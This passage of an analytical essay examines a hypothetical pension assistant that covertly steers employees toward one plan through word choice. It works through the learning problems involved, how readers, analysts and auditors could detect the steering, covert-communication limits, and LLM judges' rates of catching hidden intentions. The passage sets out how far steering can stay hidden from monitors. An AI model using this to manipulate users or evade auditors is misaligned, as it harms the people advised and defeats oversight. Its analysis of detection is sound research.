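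A company could reduce the risk by using proxies to make everyday choices and occasionally checking those proxies against real outcomes. Han and colleagues propose training separate reward models for results that arrive at different times, which would let slow results correct the fast ones. But the check would have to wait for the slow results. In the example of the word "unvarying", that would mean collecting nearly 20,000 signatures.

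### What delay costs, and when learning fails

A fixed delay does little harm to a system that faces the same choice many times. Suppose the assistant has to choose between "steady" and "flat" in 100,000 conversations with different employees, and learns each result only after another 1,000 conversations. It makes its first 1,000 choices without any results and is always 1,000 results behind after that. If "steady" wins one more signature per hundred conversations, and the assistant uses each word half the time while it waits, it loses about five signatures in this initial period. That loss depends on the length of the delay and doesn't keep growing with the number of conversations. In general, a fixed delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it, provided the right answer stays the same.

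If the right answer changes faster than results arrive, the assistant will always be learning about a situation that has passed. It can also go wrong by treating a late result as a negative one. An employee who hasn't signed after a week may still be thinking it over, so an assistant that counts the delay as a refusal will undervalue words that work slowly. In *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing*, Feng, Dai and Gao (2025) give the example of a special offer that has no effect until hours or days after someone sees it, and warn that ignoring the lag can make a system short-sighted. They tested their method only on records of past clicks, so they didn't measure how much damage such a lag does.

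Missing results are more dangerous than late ones. Suppose 550 of 1,000 employees choose Plan A after reading "steady", and 500 of another 1,000 choose it after reading "flat". The assistant learns an employee's choice only if she comes back with another question. Among those who chose Plan A, 40 per cent come back after "steady" and 60 per cent after "flat", perhaps because the "flat" group feels less sure of its choice. Half of those who chose Plan B come back with either word. Plan A's share of the results the assistant sees is therefore 49 per cent for "steady" and 55 per cent for "flat", so "flat" wrongly appears to be the better word for steering people to Plan A.

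More conversations would only make the assistant more confident in its mistake. It can't detect the problem from the results it has, because the same figures would appear if "flat" really were better and results went missing at random. It would have to obtain the missing forms or know why they were missing. This problem is plausible in practice, since PEARL's final analysis left out 43 per cent of the people enrolled, and Lee and colleagues found that the data weren't missing completely at random.

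Learning can fail even with complete results if something else influences both the choice of word and the outcome, a problem statisticians call *confounding*. GPT-5's emotional messages raised this problem, and REINFORCE may be another example. On days when patients received a message about their recent record of taking medication, they took about 91 per cent of their doses, compared with about 76 per cent on days with most other kinds of message. The algorithm chose who received these messages, and it may have sent them mainly to patients who were taking their medication anyway, which could explain the higher figure.

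The pension assistant could easily create the same illusion. Suppose that 70 of 100 cheerful employees and 30 of 100 doubtful ones will sign for Plan A, whatever wording they read. The assistant uses "steady" with 80 of the cheerful employees and 20 of the doubtful ones, and "flat" with the rest. Of those who read "steady", 62 per cent will sign for Plan A, compared with 38 per cent of those who read "flat".

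The assistant can correct for this problem if it chose the words partly at random and recorded the probabilities. It can then give more weight to results from words it was unlikely to choose for that employee. Each cheerful employee who read "steady" counts as 1.25 people, since she had an 80 per cent chance of getting that word, and each doubtful one counts as 5, since the chance was 20 per cent. With these weights, both words come out at 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues used a version of this method, called importance sampling, to retrain PEARL's algorithm. The method fails when a word had zero probability of being chosen, because there are then no results to reweight.

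Even with every remedy, what the assistant learns from the employee's signature can help it only with somebody else.

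## What staying unnoticed costs

An assistant that learns from thousands of signatures produces thousands of conversations that other people can read. The last premise of the closed-loop reply is that the corrections and the repetition don't reveal the purpose. Whether that holds depends on the observer, because a pattern that one person can't see may be obvious to another.

### The reader, the analyst and the auditor

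The reader sees only her own conversation. Suppose each of the assistant's six messages contains one word for Plan A's income and one for Plan B's, and an impartial writer would pick the word that favours Plan A half the time. An impartial writer would then have a 1 in 4,096 chance of favouring Plan A in all 12 choices. If the assistant does so, the conversation contains evidence of steering, but to use it the reader would have to count adjectives and know how an impartial writer chooses them. The crime-metaphor and autocomplete experiments suggest that few people do anything like this.

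An *analyst*, such as a journalist or a regulator, compares many conversations. If the assistant chose the favourable word 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the analyst would need about 200 choices, or 17 conversations, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 52 per cent, the analyst would need about 4,900 choices, or 400 conversations. These figures hold only if the choices are independent. If the assistant tends to repeat whichever word it used first, each conversation contains less evidence and the analyst needs more of them.

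The analyst can establish that the wording leans one way, but not why. As with the spread of "delve", a lean toward "steady" may be an unintended habit left over from training. The total counts of the two words may also look even if the assistant uses "steady" with employees who like the word and "flat" with those who don't. To detect this, the analyst would have to compare each word with the reply that came before it.

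An *auditor* can ask the system for the same explanation a thousand times, or swap the names of the two plans and check whether the flattering words follow the name. This gives her a comparison that neither the reader nor the analyst has. However, she sees only how the assistant treats her and the users she invents. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which a model answered properly in most cases but subtly steered its advice when a user seemed vulnerable. An auditor who never posed as such a user would miss this, though the user might notice that something was wrong.

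### Why secrecy and control conflict

Repeated pushes in one direction add up in the analyst's counts as well as in the employee's leaning.

In the earlier example, 100 pushes match the random drift only if the assistant uses the favourable word every time. An analyst who expects an even split would become suspicious long before the hundredth choice, because an impartial writer picks ten favourable words in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

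Now suppose the pattern must never look stranger than an ordinary chance fluctuation. In n even choices, the number of favourable words typically differs from n/2 by ½√n. If the assistant is limited to an excess of that size, favourable words outnumber unfavourable ones by √n. With each favourable word moving the employee 0.1 points toward Plan A and each unfavourable one moving her 0.1 points away,

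total push = 0.1 × √n

typical random drift = 1 × √n.

The push is then a tenth of the drift, whether after 100 choices or a million. The chance that she has moved toward Plan A overall stays at 54 per cent, compared with 84 per cent after 100 pushes without the restriction. So repetition no longer overcomes the noise if the analyst sees every word and knows the normal proportions.

The assistant also gives up much of its steering while it varies its wording to learn which word works. It has to learn from noisy outcomes, while the analyst can read the words directly. If the assistant used both words equally while learning and then switched to "steady" every time, about ten choices would reveal the change, because the analyst could compare them with its wording in the earlier conversations.

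Weaker pushes are harder to spot, but the cap on authority was already the assistant's main problem, and secrecy lowers the cap further.

### The square-root law

Information theorists have studied a similar conflict in radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who transmits to a recipient while an observer tries to tell whether the sender is transmitting. The recipient and the observer each receive the signal mixed with random noise. The observer can raise a false alarm when the sender is silent, or miss a real transmission. If he guessed by tossing a coin, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to 1. The sender wants to keep their sum close to 1, however the observer analyses what he receives.

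Bash and colleagues proved that under this condition, the sender can reliably transmit only on the order of √n bits over n uses of the channel. If the sender tries to exceed that order, then as n grows, either the observer will almost certainly detect the transmission or the recipient won't be able to decode it reliably.

The law comes from the way evidence accumulates. *Relative entropy*, written D, measures how much evidence one observation gives on average that the sender is silent, when that is the truth. If a transmission changes some feature of what the observer receives, such as its average power, by a small amount δ, then

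D ≈ J × δ² / 2

where J is a constant that measures how sensitive the observations are to such a change. Because δ is squared, halving the change cuts the evidence per observation to a quarter. Evidence from independent observations adds up, so n observations supply n × J × δ² / 2. To hold that total fixed as n grows, the sender has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/√n.

In the radio case, δ is the power of the signal, and a weak signal carries a number of bits per use proportional to its power. Since δ is proportional to 1/√n, the total over n uses is proportional to √n.

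Suppose the recipient and the observer face equally strong noise, and the observer's two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.9. By Bash and colleagues' formulas, the signal's power over 10,000 uses of the channel can be about 0.28 per cent of the noise power, which allows about 20 bits in total. Over a million uses, the power has to fall to 0.028 per cent, which allows about 200 bits. A hundred times as many uses therefore carry only ten times as much hidden information. If the sender kept the original power for all million uses, an observer who only measured the average power could bring that sum down to about 0.3.

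The observer can do this without knowing anything about the sender's code. Similarly, an analyst who counts words doesn't need to know why the assistant prefers "steady". Bash and colleagues also show that a sender can't exceed the limit by retransmitting messages.

They describe a related law for *steganography*, the hiding of messages in ordinary objects such as images. Someone can safely alter only on the order of √n symbols in an object made of n symbols. This is closer to the assistant's situation, because the cover comes from ordinary variation in the object rather than from noise on a channel. A hundred times as much text would allow only about ten times as many altered words.

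### What the law assumes

*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the law from the bell-curve noise of the original proof to many other kinds of noise. But the law also rests on several assumptions besides the kind of noise, and steering satisfies only some of them.

A sender and recipient normally need to agree on a secret beforehand. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), they don't need one if the recipient's channel is better than the observer's. The employee shares no secret with the assistant, but she also has no message to decode. The limit on bits therefore doesn't apply directly to steering, but the reasoning about how evidence accumulates still applies, and it also explains the 0.1 × √n in the pension example.

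*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square-root law for channels with a finite set of symbols, except when silence looks exactly like some mixture of the other signals. This exception is of little use for steering that always goes in one direction. Steering everyone toward Plan A with the same word means using that word more often than an impartial writer would, which changes the proportions the analyst counts.

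The observer is also assumed to know when any transmission would take place. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, point out that he often doesn't, and study how much the sender gains from this. The limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible transmission times.

Most importantly for language, the observer must know what normal looks like. If he isn't sure how strong the noise usually is, he can't tell a faint signal from slightly louder noise. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that the sender can then transmit at a constant rate, so the hidden information grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

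### Controlling a system in secret

Sending information is a different task from controlling something. Amihood and Cohen (2022), in *Covertly Controlling a Linear System*, ask whether a controller can influence a system without an observer noticing that anyone is controlling it. Their system follows the rule

next state = a × state + noise − control

which is the same kind of model as the reader with habits, for whom a is 0.9. The observer sees the state at every step without error, and knows a, the statistics of the noise and the form that the control would take. In the pension case, this would be someone who could read the employee's leaning directly.

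If a is greater than 1, the system's state tends to move further and further from zero. Amihood and Cohen prove that nobody can stabilise such a system covertly, because the stability itself reveals the control. With a at 1.1 and noise of 1 point per step, an uncontrolled state would typically be about 256 points from zero after 50 steps. If the observer finds it within 10 points, which would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, he can conclude that someone is holding it there. Similarly, if people's opinions really were chaotic, anyone who could track them would readily notice an assistant keeping them steady.

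When a is less than 1, the result depends on the controller's goal and how much information it has. One controller receives only whether the state is above or below zero, and pushes it back by a fixed amount. The observer subtracts a times the previous state from the current one. Without control, the remainder is just noise, so if its average energy is too high, he concludes that someone is interfering. For a reader with a at 0.9 and uniformly distributed noise, Amihood and Cohen's formula gives about 75 observations to bring the observer's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection down to a combined 0.1. However, the pushes in this example are large, at about 80 per cent of the biggest random shift.

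Another controller sees the exact state and uses it to change the value of a. Amihood and Cohen prove that this can stay hidden if the change is small and the observer's time is limited. If the observer's errors must add up to at least 0.9, their conditions allow an increase from 0.9 to 0.904, provided the observer sees fewer than 452 steps. If a sum of 0.7 is acceptable, the value can rise to 0.93, but only for fewer than 62 steps. These are guarantees, so larger changes might also go unnoticed.

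A controller could also erase the system's memory once, by replacing its current state with a random but typical one. For a sum of at least 0.9, Amihood and Cohen can guarantee secrecy only if a is below about 0.2, which means the system already forgets at least 80 per cent of its state at every step. A sudden break with yesterday's opinion would stand out in a reader with strong habits.

Amihood and Cohen conclude that there is a three-way trade-off between secrecy, the quality of control and the amount of information the controller uses. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of information, since the controller with more information also had a different goal. The hidden forms of control achieve very little for the pension assistant. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.904 widens the reader's spread around her settled view from 2.29 to 2.34 points, but it doesn't move her toward Plan A.

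The same analysis applies to a constant push toward Plan A. If the assistant pushes by 0.1 points at every step against noise of 1 point, the observer's remainders average 0.1 instead of zero, and he needs about 780 readings for an 80 per cent chance of noticing. By then the push has long since had its full effect of 1 point on this reader. So weak steering may well escape someone who watches only opinions. Someone who reads the assistant's words is far more likely to notice it, because a run of ten favourable choices is already suspicious. An earlier version of *Covertly Controlling a Linear System* (2022) also considers an observer who sees the control signal itself, which is closer to reading the transcripts.

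### Language has no fixed normal

In both results, the observer has an exact description of normal behaviour. No such description exists for explanations of pension plans. The usual share of "steady" depends on the topic, the version of the model and how the user writes. Suppose the analyst knows only that an impartial writer would use the favourable word between 45 and 65 per cent of the time. She then can't tell from a share of 60 per cent whether the model is steering, even after a million conversations, because more data reduces chance variation but not her uncertainty about what is normal.

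That uncertainty helps the assistant, but staying unnoticed still weakens its push. If the impartial share is 50 per cent, using the favourable word 60 per cent of the time gives a net push of only 0.02 points per choice instead of 0.1. The push would then take 2,500 choices to match the random drift, compared with 100 if the assistant used the favourable word every time. At 12 choices per conversation, that is more than 200 conversations with one employee, even if the effect of every word lasts.

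Personalisation makes the analyst's task even harder because people expect an assistant to adapt its vocabulary to them. She can't treat different words for different employees as a sign of steering. She would have to show that the adaptations consistently favour Plan A across employees.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by swapping the names of the plans and checking whether the flattering words follow the names. If they do, she doesn't need to know how often people normally write "steady". But this test works only if the objective is tied to the name. If the assistant favours fixed incomes in general, "steady" will describe the fixed income in both versions, just as it would in an honest explanation.

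### Detecting hidden agendas in practice

Srivastav and colleagues tested how well language models can detect hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's output that can steer users. They defined ten categories, including commercial, political and emotional manipulation. For each category, they chose three publicly available models and gave them five prompts likely to bring out the behaviour. Every model produced at least one example, though not on every prompt or in every run.

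For the main test, the researchers had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with a hidden intention in half of the answers. Ten other language models then judged which answers contained one. One of these judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed 12 per cent of the hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless answers when it was told which category to look for. When it was told to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20 per cent and wrongly flagged 19 per cent.

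Among the other judges on the general task, OpenAI's o3 missed 52 per cent of the hidden intentions but flagged only 3 per cent of harmless answers, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed 2 per cent but flagged 66 per cent. In an additional test, the newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden intentions (27 per cent). The judges did somewhat better when given all ten definitions at once, but still worse than when given the category.

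Even at the best of these error rates, most alarms would be false if hidden intentions were rare. Suppose 100 answers in 10,000 contain one. With GPT-4.1's rates for a known category, an auditor would catch 88 of them but also get 990 false alarms, so about 11 out of 12 flagged answers would be harmless. Srivastav and colleagues argue that this makes bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, difficult to enforce. They add that there is no agreed definition of manipulation-free behaviour, so an auditor may be unable to tell which alarms are false.

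Their test was also easier than detecting covert lexical steering, because it used single answers with overt manipulation. A judge that misses an open emotional appeal is unlikely to flag the word "steady". Even a better judge might not help, because one near-synonym in one answer is almost no evidence of steering. The evidence is in the pattern across many answers, and Srivastav and colleagues leave audits of such patterns to future work.

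Their results therefore don't show that an analyst with thousands of conversations would fail. Even an unreliable judge can be useful when its verdicts are combined. In the example above, the 100 hidden intentions would raise the share of flagged answers from 10 to about 10.8 per cent, and an analyst could detect that rise with roughly 11,600 answers, without knowing which were manipulative. She would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, though. If harmless answers about pensions triggered the judge 11 per cent of the time instead of 10, she would see a slightly larger rise with no steering.
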